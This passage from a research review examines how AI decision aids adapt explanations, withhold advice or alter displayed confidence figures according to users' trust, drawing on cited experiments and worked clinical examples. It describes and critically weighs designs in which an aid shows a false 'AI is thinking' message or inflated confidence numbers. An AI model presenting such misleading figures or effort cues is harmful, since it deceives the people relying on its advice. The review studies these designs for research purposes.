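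The standard message had little visible effect. When it appeared alone during over-trust, *H* stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six over-trust cases where the researchers tried it, but it did so by improving the chatbot, which raised *M*, rather than by making users more careful. *H* also rose in three of the six cases. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the design and do not claim that it improves people's decisions.

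*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) is further from practical use. It proposes an indicator that learns when a person should trust an AI, but tests the indicator on data from earlier experiments and leaves its effect on real users to future work.

### Explanations matched to reported trust

Srinivasan and Thomason ran the fullest tests with people. They asked participants to rate their trust from 0 to 10 rather than estimating it, and each rating determined what the participant saw on the next problem. The sessions were the same kind of 30-question session used in their work on inferring trust.

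Lay participants with university degrees answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for a written list of symptoms. Each condition had 30 lay participants or 20 doctors. In most experiments, the researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its accuracy. The calibrated version was right 71% of the time. An overconfident version, used only for science questions, was right 64% of the time.

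A preliminary study in which doctors received no added help confirmed that their trust ratings were a useful sign of likely mistakes. When doctors reported high trust, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When they reported low trust, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The researchers then tried several additions, including *supporting explanations*, which give reasons why the AI's answer is right, and *counter-explanations*, which give reasons why it may be wrong.

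| What the system added | Trust rating that triggered it | Effect at those moments, compared with adding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Below 5 | Under-reliance 13–31% lower, accuracy 10–19% higher |
| Counter-explanation | Above 8 | Over-reliance 10–23% lower, accuracy 8–20% higher |
| Ten-second pause after the advice | Above 8 | Fewer reliance errors overall, higher accuracy |
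| "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice | Below 5 | No clear improvement |

The sum of the two error rates also fell, by 9% to 38% with supporting explanations and by 19% to 36% with counter-explanations. The sum matters because a warning can easily reduce one error while increasing the other, as happened when Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident.

Showing explanations on every problem worked less well than showing them selectively. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate overall. On science questions with the calibrated AI, this also increased under-reliance among people whose trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants had read too many persuasive explanations for wrong answers and stopped believing any of them. Counter-explanations also helped less when they were always shown,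 and with the overconfident AI, high-trust users did worse with them than with no explanation. People made fewer reliance errors overall when the two selective rules were combined, with supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust, than with either rule alone. The researchers tested this combination only with the calibrated AI.

The pause and the "thinking" message each delayed the user by ten seconds, and both were tested only on science questions. The pause came after the advice, so the user could spend it reconsidering. The message appeared before the advice and was false, because the simulated AI did no extra reasoning. The researchers had hoped that apparent effort would win over distrustful users, but it didn't.

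In the last experiment, the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B replaced the simulated AI. For each science question, the model produced ten lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The most common answer became its advice, and the share of the ten that agreed became its confidence. When a user's trust was low, they also saw one of the lines of reasoning for the advice. When it was high, they saw one that reached the other answer, if there was one. Thirty people used this version, and thirty used one without explanations.

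| Measure | Trust rating | No explanation | Matched explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance | Below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance | Above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both error rates | Below 5 or above 8 | 83.5% | 68.2% |

As in the table of 100 disagreements, the two error rates add up to 1 − (*a* − *b*). The last row therefore shows that *a* − *b*, the share of right advice people accepted minus the share of wrong advice they accepted, grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. So the explanations seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad, as well as making distrustful users more willing to accept advice and trusting users less willing.

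The significance tests for these gains cover only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may themselves have changed which users reported low or high trust. If supporting explanations raise the trust of easily persuaded users, those who still report trust below 5 are no longer comparable with the low-trust users who saw no explanations. A comparison across all disagreements avoids this problem and also generally favoured the selective explanations, but the researchers did not test it for significance. Supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before the user could answer, so some of their benefit may come from the extra time.

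When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated error rates for each user, most conditions had fewer than ten users with enough low-trust or high-trust cases to measure either error, and fewer than five with enough to measure both. The results are therefore better evidence about moments of unusually low or high trust than about lasting reliance habits.

The experiments also gave the system trust ratings that it would rarely have in practice. Users rated their trust after every problem, and a busy doctor is unlikely to do that 30 times in a session. The same researchers tried to infer trust without asking, but their estimates were too inaccurate to replace the ratings. Asking for ratings did not seem to distort behaviour, since people who gave none made about as many errors.

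Participants also learned the right answer every time, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that this matters. It found that people relied more on chatbots that had been helpful than on unhelpful ones, but only if they learned the right answer after each conversation. When a diagnosis takes months to confirm, a clinician's trust may depend little on how well the AI has performed, and the pattern found in these experiments may not hold.

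Fixed cut-offs at 5 and 8 also don't account for whether the trust is deserved. A rating of 9 is reasonable for an AI that is far more accurate than the user, and a counter-explanation could do harm in that case. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise this and suggest that later systems should compare trust with the AI's actual reliability, as Okamura and Yamada designed their inequalities to do.

### Showing each user one side

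Under these rules, Ames might see only reasons to doubt a diagnosis while Boyd sees only reasons to believe it, even though the evidence about the lesion is identical. The defence is that each of them already leans one way, and the explanation supplies what they would otherwise neglect. Srinivasan and Thomason likewise describe their method as a way to offset a bias.

This defence is weak because of how the researchers obtained most of the arguments. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for a "convincing" explanation of why a given option was right, even if the model didn't believe it was. For counter-explanations, they asked for convincing reasons against an option, even if the model believed it was right. When one science question asked which property of water makes it good at dissolving salts, the AI correctly answered strong polarity. The counter-explanation also gave polarity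 as the main reason, but added that low pH could help some salts dissolve. A user would see this doubt because their trust rating was high, however strong the evidence for polarity was.

Users who readily trust AI may also be poor judges of such arguments. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people with high prior trust in AI were among the most vulnerable to deliberately misleading explanations. If Ames accepts the AI's diagnoses too easily, Ames may also be too easily convinced by its explanations of why a diagnosis could be wrong.

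The LLaMA experiment handled this better. A counter-explanation could appear only if at least one of the model's ten attempts had reached the other answer, so the doubt reflected real disagreement in the model's output. But the user's trust still determined which answer the explanation supported. If six attempts favoured one answer and four the other, a distrustful user would read only an argument for the majority answer, and a 60% confidence figure would be the only sign that four attempts had disagreed.

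An alternative to tailoring explanations is to show every user arguments both for and against the AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight AI answers, half of which were wrong. With no explanation, people accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing only for the answer raised both figures, to 74.0% and 58.0%. Arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers to 67.7% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 46.9%.

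Palod and colleagues call this the only display that improved both figures, but in their results a summary of the model's reasoning also improved both, by smaller margins (66.0% and 51.0%). With about 100 wrong answers judged in each group, chance could also easily produce a drop from 54.2% to 46.9%. Even so, the study makes two-sided explanations the obvious alternative to one-sided ones chosen according to the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test two-sided explanations, so it is unknown whether matching the argument to the user has any benefit over giving everyone a balanced explanation.

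They answer the worry about slant by arguing for *selective transparency*, which means disclosing some of an AI's reasoning at some times rather than always disclosing all of it. They say full explanations often make people over-rely on the AI, so a designer has to balance openness against good decisions. They present their method as extending systems that reveal explanations gradually or on request. They accept that selective transparency will be wrong in some settings, and leave it to those who deploy a system to weigh openness against performance there.

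The comparison with explanations on request leaves out who decides when more explanation appears. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), an earlier design study, recommends starting with a short explanation and letting the user decide when to see more. Ames could then open the cases for and against the diagnosis. In the trust-adaptive experiments, the system made that decision, and users could not ask for the opposing case.

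Srinivasan and Thomason encourage designers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust, and they reject using that model to manipulate people by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs. The "AI is thinking" message shown to distrustful users is hard to defend by that standard, because it described reasoning that never took place. The counter-explanations are harder to judge. The researchers told GPT-4o to write them so that the AI still appeared to believe its answer, while the counter-explanations in the LLaMA experiment only argued for the other option. The displayed confidence stayed the same in both cases, unlike in a system that alters the figure itself.

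## Choosing a different kind of help for each person

A system can add warnings or explanations to its advice, but it can also delay the advice, show only part of it or withhold it. Dr Ames, who accepts nearly every recommendation, might have to enter a diagnosis before seeing the aid's answer, and might get no answer on cases where the aid is likely to be wrong. Dr Boyd, who rejects nearly every recommendation, might always see the answer. An *assistance policy* is the rule a system uses to make these choices.

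Researchers usually describe such a policy in terms of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns from results which actions work best. The *state* is what the system knows when it chooses, such as the user's reliance estimate and the AI's confidence in its answer. The *action* is the form of help. The *reward* is a number that measures how well things turned out, for example 1 for a correct final diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A policy assigns an action to every state, and a good policy produces a high average reward.

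A *bandit* makes one choice at a time. It picks the help that gives Ames the best chance of diagnosing this lesion correctly and ignores any effect on later lesions. Full reinforcement learning also counts later rewards. Withholding an answer may cost Ames one mistake today but teach something that prevents three next month, and a bandit can't take that into account. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how valuable action *a* is in state *s*, and adjusts it after each decision:

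*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in that state. The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters and the method becomes a bandit algorithm.

In an early version of this idea, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, fitted a decision tree to people's past decisions. They used it to estimate when a person was more likely than the AI to be right, and adapted the AI's help accordingly. This approach estimated people's skill, and later systems also estimated how people respond to advice.

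### Hiding wrong advice from overreliers

Swaroop and colleagues built a bandit for the alien puzzles they had used to test probe questions. Its state records whether the person is an overrelier, whether the AI is certain, and whether the puzzle is easy or hard. The AI's recommendation and explanation can appear before the person answers, after a first answer, or not at all. Using data from their 2024 study, they chose the form of help that led to the most accurate answers in each state, or the faster one if two were about equally accurate.

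| AI's answer | Puzzle | Help for overreliers | Help for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Easy | Advice before answering | Advice after a first answer |
| Certain | Hard | Advice before answering | Advice before answering |
| Uncertain | Easy | No advice | Advice before answering |
| Uncertain | Hard | No advice | Advice before answering |

Uncertain advice is hidden only from people who rely too much on the AI. The reasoning is that careful people can check a wrong recommendation, rule it out and reach the right answer sooner.

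Instead of using a real confidence figure, the researchers counted the AI as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong, and as certain when it recommended the best or second-best medicine. As a result, overreliers under this policy never saw the AI recommend a wrong medicine after the probes. A real system could hide wrong advice this precisely only if it could already identify which advice was wrong.

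The second experiment tested the policy on 526 people. Everyone received random forms of help until they had answered two probe questions. The system then classified each person and randomly assigned them one of four policies. The tailored policy was designed for the person's own group, and the swapped policy was designed for the other group. The third policy always showed advice before the person answered, and the fourth chose a form of help at random for each puzzle.

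The best medicine scored 1, the second-best 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's recommendations averaged about 0.70 on this scale, and the table shows how far people scored above or below the AI.

| Policy | Overreliers: score | Overreliers: seconds per puzzle | Others: score | Others: seconds per puzzle | Everyone: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 | +0.04 |
| Swapped | −0.03 | 37.5 | +0.08 | 39.8 | +0.03 |
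| Advice always first | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 | +0.04 |
| Random | −0.10 | 39.1 | +0.09 | 48.6 | 0.00 |

Overreliers scored significantly higher with the tailored policy than with any of the other three policies. Across all participants, however, the policies did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). For participants who were not overreliers, the tailored policy did not improve accuracy, and it made them significantly slower than the swapped policy or advice that always came first. Swaroop and colleagues attribute the slowdown to how early assistance shaped participants' strategies. These participants also rated the AI as significantly more helpful under the swapped policy than under any other, including the tailored one.

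Even the overreliers' gain is modest, given the information available to the policy. Someone who copied every visible recommendation would match the AI on those puzzles. The AI scored zero on the hidden ones, about a fifth of the total, so each one the person solved would put them ahead of the AI. Solving half of them would add 0.10 to the person's average score, more than three times the overreliers' actual lead.

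### Starting with no data about the user

The alien-puzzle policy needed data from earlier participants and a test to classify each new one. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called Modiste that learns a separate policy for each person as they work, without needing either.

Modiste is a bandit algorithm whose state is the case, such as a picture or an exam question. It estimates the chance that this user will make a mistake with each form of help, starting at 50%. In the more successful of its two versions, Modiste finds the most similar cases the user has already done and averages the user's errors under each form of help. It picks the form with the lowest estimated error, after an adjustment that favors forms it has rarely tried. Once the user answers, it checks the answer and updates the estimates.

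If Ames makes more mistakes on blurred images with the aid's answer visible than without it, Modiste will tend to hide the answer on those images, whatever the cause of the mistakes. It doesn't label anyone an overrelier. But it needs the right answer immediately after every case, which a clinic often can't provide. Bhatt and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work.

The researchers tested Modiste with 80 people on two tasks. In the first, 30 people identified animals in 100 pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of how a group of other people had labelled the picture. They set up the task so that the model was reliable on deer and cats, the group on horses and frogs, and both on birds. Over the last ten pictures, the more successful version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than every alternative (p < 0.001). Each condition had five people,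 so each error rate came from only 50 answers.

In the second task, 50 people answered 60 exam questions on computer science, US foreign policy, biology and mathematics. They worked alone or saw answers from an older OpenAI language model. Both versions of Modiste did better than leaving people to work alone, but no better than always showing the model's answer. Most participants did better with the model's help, so withholding it offered little benefit. Modiste still adapted sensibly to individuals, often hiding the model's answers on mathematics, the model's weak subject, from people who were good at it.

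Simulations suggest that Modiste might achieve more if users differed in where they needed help. The researchers simulated exam-takers who did better alone on some subjects and with the model on others. The more successful version of Modiste brought these users within 5 percentage points of the lowest error rate they could have achieved, compared with 12 points when they always saw the model's answer.

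### Right answers now or better skills later

An aid that maximizes correct answers may leave its users no better at the task. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained separate policies for accuracy and for learning. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) publicized the research in 2026, but the results had already appeared in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

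Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person with particular goals and health problems. The system could show them:

- a recommendation with an explanation
- the explanation alone
- a button that revealed both on request
- nothing

The state included the person's need for cognition (high or low), their score on three unaided questions, and their record so far on the concept being tested, such as safety or exercise intensity. It also included the concept itself and whether the AI was right. For this last input, the researchers used the AI's actual correctness, as in the alien puzzles, although Harvard SEAS describes it as how confident the AI model is.

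The reward combined two results:

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept correctly without help. Each is 0 otherwise. The accuracy policy set both λ and γ to 0, which made it a bandit. The learning policy set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99, so it used full reinforcement learning. The researchers trained both on data from 142 people who had received help at random.

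They then ran experiments with 316 and 964 new participants. The table shows the share of correct answers while people had access to help, grouped by need for cognition (NFC).

| Kind of help | First experiment, high NFC | First experiment, low NFC | Second experiment, high NFC | Second experiment, low NFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Learning policy | 66% | 68% | 67% | 68% |
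| Policy for both goals | not tested | not tested | 72% | 73% |
| Always recommendation and explanation | 67% | 65% | 69% | 67% |
| Always explanation alone | not tested | not tested | 69% | 70% |
| Random | not tested | not tested | 68% | 68% |
| The AI by itself | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

In all four groups, the accuracy policy outperformed always showing a recommendation and explanation by 5 to 10 percentage points. In two groups, people using the policy also did significantly better than the AI alone. These results are stronger evidence than those of the alien experiment because the gain appeared in two samples and for both kinds of participant.

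Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with low need for cognition scored 66% on the later unaided test after using the learning policy, compared with 56% after the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). But those who always saw recommendations and explanations scored 64%, so the learning policy did little better than the ordinary display. In the second experiment, both policies led to scores of 62%. People with high need for cognition learned about equally well from either policy in both experiments.

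Showing an explanation without the recommendation was also risky. In the first experiment, when the AI was wrong, people chose the worse exercises 72% of the time with the explanation alone, compared with 63% when they also saw the recommendation and 58% when they could ask for advice. The explanations were true but irrelevant, and still pointed towards the wrong option. In the second experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from full advice, but they also over-relied more. If Ames responded the same way, showing only the explanations could teach Ames more but also lead to more wrong diagnoses.

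In two-stage help, a simpler alternative, everyone answers first and then sees the AI's advice. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared this with personalized help and no AI among 159 people who predicted strangers' incomes. Participants first practised judging how likely they were to be right. Both kinds of AI help improved accuracy over no AI, but only two-stage help brought people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Cau and Spano attribute the improvements to people copying the AI's answers and confidence too closely rather than weighing its advice.

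Their first study, with 128 people on the same kind of task, also showed a problem with personalizing by self-confidence. It classified 90.6% of participants as overconfident and only 0.8% as underconfident, so a system that chose help by these categories alone would give nearly everyone the same kind.

### Tailoring to the person or to the case

An assistance policy can adapt to the case, for instance by hiding an answer that is probably wrong, or to the person, by hiding that answer only from certain users. Most of the gains in these experiments seem to come from adapting to the case.

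Buçinca and colleagues found that their accuracy policy worked mainly by withholding advice when the AI was wrong. The versions for people with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). The version for people low in the trait sometimes offered advice on request when the AI was wrong, but this had much the same effect as withholding it, because they asked for it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in the trait. Need for cognition significantly changed the learning policy, which showed explanations alone more often to people low in the trait, but that policy had no reliable benefit. The accuracy policy also used each person's skill, but no condition tested the policy without it, so its contribution is unknown.

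The alien-puzzle experiment allows a more direct estimate. The same rule, which hid every wrong recommendation, applied to overreliers with the tailored policy and to other people with the swapped policy. Combining their results gives an estimate of what would happen if the rule applied to everyone. With the group sizes implied by the test statistics, 226 overreliers and 272 others, the average score would be about 0.06 above the AI's, compared with 0.04 for the tailored policy. Chance could easily produce that gap, but the average time per puzzle would also fall from about 42 seconds to 37. Even choosing the highest-scoring policy for each group after seeing the results would raise the average only to about 0.06 above the AI's, so in this experiment, knowing who over-relied added almost nothing to knowing when the AI was wrong.

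Bhatt and colleagues included the most useful comparison, a "population-wide" policy that varied the help by case but not by person. Modiste beat this shared policy on the animal pictures. However, the researchers had made the same kind of help dependable for the same animals for everyone, so a good shared policy should have worked nearly as well as a personal one. They built theirs by majority vote among ten policies learned from earlier participants, which may explain its poor result. On the exam questions, where people's knowledge naturally differed, Modiste and the shared policy had similar average results.

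These experiments may underestimate the value of knowing the person, because in two of the three the policy could identify every AI mistake. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases with two possible diagnoses, and Ames, Boyd and their more discerning colleague Dr Cole would each get 60% right alone. When they disagree with the aid, they accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the earlier table of 100 disagreements. A perfect error detector would hide all 20 wrong answers, while a more realistic one would hide 16 of them along with 16 right ones.

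| Clinician | Change in correct diagnoses with the perfect detector | Change with the imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | +11 | +3 |
| Boyd | +1 | 0 |
| Cole | +1 | −5 |

With the perfect detector, hiding the flagged answers helps all three people, so the system doesn't need to estimate anyone's reliance. With the imperfect one, hiding them still helps Ames, but Cole gets five fewer diagnoses right, because Cole makes good use of the correct answers that get hidden. Tailoring the help to each person is then worthwhile, although someone like Ames gains only three diagnoses in total instead of eleven. Probe questions would be enough for this, because the system only has to identify Ames.

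To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train at least two policies on the same data and randomly assign people to them. One would use only information about the case, such as the AI's confidence and the difficulty of the question. The other would also use the reliance estimate. The difference between their results would measure the value of tailoring to the person. A third group could get a policy based on another, randomly chosen user's estimate, which would show whether the estimate has to be about the right person. All the policies would have to use a real model's confidence, including its errors.

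## Changing the confidence figure itself, and whether that is honest

The systems described so far change what surrounds the confidence figure, or whether it appears. A *confidence transformation* changes the number itself, so the aid might calculate 80% but show the user a different figure. If Dr Ames trusts an 80% figure too much and Dr Boyd trusts it too little, a system could show Ames a lower figure and Boyd a higher one, in the hope that both end up about 80% sure. Researchers have tested transformations that are the same for all users, but the per-person version is still only an idea.

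### One transformation for everyone

The idea comes from *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), which tested whether people make better decisions when an AI overstates its confidence. Each participant answered 32 two-option questions on one of four tasks: judging which period a painting came from, which US city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or how much a person in census data earned. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale from one option to the other, with complete uncertainty in the middle. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The researchers produced the advice by averaging earlier participants' answers, not by running an AI model. This made the advice more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, and they found it roughly calibrated.

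After seeing the advice, the first 246 participants moved the pointer only about half the time. The researchers therefore modelled the response in two stages, *activation* (whether a person moves the pointer at all) and *integration* (how far they move it if they do). A small neural network predicted each stage from 12 inputs, including the confidence of the person's first answer, the confidence of the advice, and personal details such as age, sex and education. On new people, the integration network accounted for 73% of the variation in how far they moved the pointer.

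The transformation works on *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 for a probability of 50% and about 1.39 for 80%. If *L* is the log-odds of the model confidence in the recommended answer, then:

log-odds of displayed confidence = α*L* + β

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the figure unchanged. A larger α makes the displayed figure climb faster as model confidence rises, and β sets a minimum. With both at 1, for example, 80% becomes 92%, 55% becomes 77%, and no advice appears with less than 73% confidence. The recommended answer always stays the same.

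To choose α and β, Vodrahalli and colleagues used the two networks as a stand-in for real users. They looked for the values that minimized the expected loss of the final answer:

(1 − *P*) × loss of the first answer + *P* × loss of the predicted revised answer

Here *P* is the predicted chance that the person moves the pointer. The loss is logarithmic, so it is small for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. The best β was large, so even nearly undecided advice appeared fairly confident.

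The researchers then recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the transformed advice. The transformed advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and incomes, where it was right 78% of the time. The same α and β also helped new participants in the UK:

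| Task (UK participants) | Change in final accuracy | Change in confidence in the right answer (scale from −1 to 1) | Change in how often people moved the pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | +8.5 points | +0.150 | +10.1 points |
| Cities | +1.7 points | +0.140 | +16.9 points |
| Both | +5.2 points | +0.149 | +14.3 points |

With the two countries combined, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

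Much of this gain probably came from people following the advice more often. Unaided participants got 64% of the paintings right, while the advice was right 90% of the time, so almost any push towards it would help. A further test with 100 people supports this explanation. One group saw the same high confidence figure with every piece of advice, so the figure no longer showed which advice was more likely to be right. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with the constant figure, 28.5 with the fitted transformation and 19.0 with the original advice. The experiments did not test whether truthfully telling people that the advice outperforms most people would have worked as well.

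The word "uncalibrated" in the title also needs some caution, because Vodrahalli and colleagues report calibration for the four tasks together. On paintings alone, where the advice was unusually accurate, raising the confidence figures may have brought some of them closer to the advice's actual accuracy.

The researchers say explicitly that they did not personalize the transformation in these experiments. The networks used personal details during fitting, but the resulting α and β were the same for all users. The researchers add that with a perfect model of how one person uses advice, they could correct that person's biases exactly, raising the confidence figure in some cases and lowering it in others, but that nobody can model an individual perfectly.

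In one of their theoretical examples of such a correction, a user follows advice only if its confidence exceeds their own by at least 10 percentage points. If this user is 75% sure of one answer and the AI is 80% sure of the other, the user ignores the advice unless the display shows at least 85%. The best display then exaggerates the AI's confidence just enough for the user to follow the advice. If the advice is so uncertain that even this exaggeration would do more harm than good, the figure should stay as it is.

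Nizri and colleagues also altered the figure in the same way for everyone, but they started from prospect theory instead of data on their own participants. They reasoned that if people give a stated 90% the weight of 80%, a system should show 90% when the true figure is 80%. Their formula approximately reverses the theory's weighting curve. With the parameter they took from US respondents, it turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 13%, so if the true chance of rain were 80%, the displayed chances of rain and no rain would add up to 107%.

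In their two experiments, with 150 and 175 people, applying this correction to a calibrated model's figures made decisions follow the predictions more closely. Reported trust did not change. A closer match does not necessarily mean better decisions, because a person with good private information may be right to depart from the prediction. Nizri and colleagues leave it to future work to fit the parameter to a particular task or population.

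### A different figure for each reader

No published experiment appears to have changed the displayed confidence figure according to a person's reliance habit. The following example uses invented values for Ames and Boyd to show how this might work.

Suppose each user reads a displayed figure as if its log-odds were multiplied by a personal factor, *b*. A user with a *b* of 1 takes the figure at face value. An 80% seems higher than it is to a user with a *b* above 1, and lower to a user with a *b* below 1. This is a simple case of a standard formula for distorted probabilities, which *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* applies to people's choices between uncertain rewards. People seem to differ in the direction of the distortion. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people estimated relative frequencies in a changing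 display. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, which is consistent with a *b* below 1, but a few did the opposite.

To make a user read the true figure correctly, the system divides the figure's log-odds by *b* before showing it. In the earlier transformation, α is 1/*b* and β is 0. An 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1. Ames, with a *b* of 1.5, reads these as 4^1.5 = 8 to 1, or 89%. Boyd, with a *b* of 0.5, reads them as 4^0.5 = 2 to 1, or 67%.

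| User | Reads an unaltered 80% as | Figure that the user would read as 80% | Result if the system confuses the two users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames (*b* = 1.5) | 89% | 72% | Sees 94%, reads it as 98.5% |
| Boyd (*b* = 0.5) | 67% | 94% | Sees 72%, reads it as 61% |

The most harmful mistake is showing Ames the display tailored to Boyd. The aid has a 20% chance of being wrong. Ames thinks the chance is 11% with the unaltered display and only 1.5% with Boyd's.

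Whether tailoring helps on average depends on how often the system mistakes one type of user for the other and how much weight is given to unwarranted near-certainty. Suppose half of all users are like Ames and half like Boyd, and the system identifies 70% of them correctly, which is roughly how stable over-reliance was in the 2024 study by Swaroop and colleagues. Showing everyone 80% would leave their beliefs an average of 11 percentage points from the truth, while tailoring would reduce this to about 6. But tailoring would do worse than showing everyone 80% on the logarithmic loss that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, because a few users would become almost certain of advice that is wrong one time in five. By that measure, tailoring would do better only if the system classified at least 82% of users correctly.

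A designer could reduce the danger by correcting only part of the distortion. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems should allow for errors in their model of the user.

The system would also need to know why someone over-relies. Ames might read 80% as 89% because of a *b* of 1.5, or because Ames doubles the odds that any advice from a computer is right. Both explanations give the same result at 80%, but Ames would read 60% as 65% under the first and 75% under the second. To tell them apart, the system would have to observe Ames's decisions at several levels of displayed confidence. Probe questions alone would not be enough. If Ames accepts nearly every recommendation without looking at the figure, changing it will have no effect.

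### Different figures that are still true

Two users can see different confidence figures for the same AI output without either being false. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested such a display in a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and stated how confident they were that a card drawn from the whole pile would be red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their answer.

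A calibrated figure can still be hard to combine with what a person already knows. People will sensibly be more willing to bet on red when either their own confidence or the AI's confidence rises. But if both are based on overlapping information, red may be less likely in some rounds where both are higher. The researchers call the largest such drop in probability the *maximum alignment error*. For one group, they chose the visible cards so that this drop was large while the AI remained calibrated.

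They then corrected the display for a new group. They sorted other participants' rounds by the player's stated confidence and the AI's figure, and calculated the actual share of red cards in each category. The new players saw this share instead of the AI's original figure. Two players with the same AI output could therefore see different numbers if they had stated different confidence, and each number matched the share of red cards in rounds like theirs.

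The correction reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the better colour only about two percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was the better one and weak when it was not. The study involved 703 people, 302 of whom provided the data for the correction. It is the closest published experiment to a personalized confidence figure, but the same rule applied to everyone, and the figure depended on the player's confidence in that round rather than on a lasting habit.

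An aid for skin lesions could use the same principle. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was right less often when the person had started with a different answer. Once Ames or Boyd has entered a diagnosis that differs from the aid's, the aid could truthfully lower its confidence figure. It could lower the figure further for a clinician whose diagnoses are usually right, because disagreement with that clinician is stronger evidence that the aid is wrong. But if Ames and Boyd are equally skilled, this method gives them the same number, because their different ways of responding to advice are not evidence about the lesion.

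A designer can also change the figure's format and keep its value, for example by showing "80%" as "right in 8 out of 10 similar cases". In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), people without medical training screened images for skin cancer with an AI's help. The study compared no confidence information, an uncalibrated percentage, a calibrated percentage and a calibrated frequency. Calibrating the percentage made no significant difference to how people relied on the AI, but the frequency format seemed to help them adjust their reliance. People who said they knew more about statistics also appeared more likely to switch to the AI's answer, and Cao and colleagues suggest that personalized aids could take such differences into account. A system could choose the clearest format for each user without telling anyone something untrue.

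### Why an altered figure looks false

The objection to the per-person transformation is simple when applied to Boyd's screen:

1. By presenting 94% as the aid's confidence, the designers tell Boyd that answers with this figure are right about 94% of the time.
2. On Boyd's screen, answers with this figure are right about 80% of the time.
3. The designers know this, because their software calculates the 94% from the 80%.
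4. The designers therefore tell Boyd something that they know to be false.

The users interviewed by Warren and colleagues read percentages in several ways, but none of those readings makes the 94% true, because the designers chose it to influence Boyd and did not measure anything it could describe. The conclusion therefore holds even if a percentage does not make such a definite claim. Most of the interviewees also preferred percentages to words such as "high" because numbers seemed more exact, and a designer who uses a number benefits from that impression.

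Verbal confidence labels leave more room for adjustment than numbers do. Fregosi and colleagues note that researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in some studies and medium in others. If a system showed "high" to Boyd and "medium" to Ames for the same 80%, neither label would be plainly false, but the labels would still mislead them if they assumed that everyone's labels followed the same rule.

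Vodrahalli and colleagues accept part of the objection. They agree that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They also suggest viewing the altered figure as a "nudge" that helps people absorb what a probability means. That comparison understates the change, because a nudge usually alters how a choice is presented, for example by changing a form's default option, while replacing 80% with 94% alters a fact the person is using to choose. Fregosi and colleagues also say that strategically amplified confidence raises concerns about transparency and over-reliance, especially where people remain accountable for the decision.

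### Whether honesty lies in the belief produced

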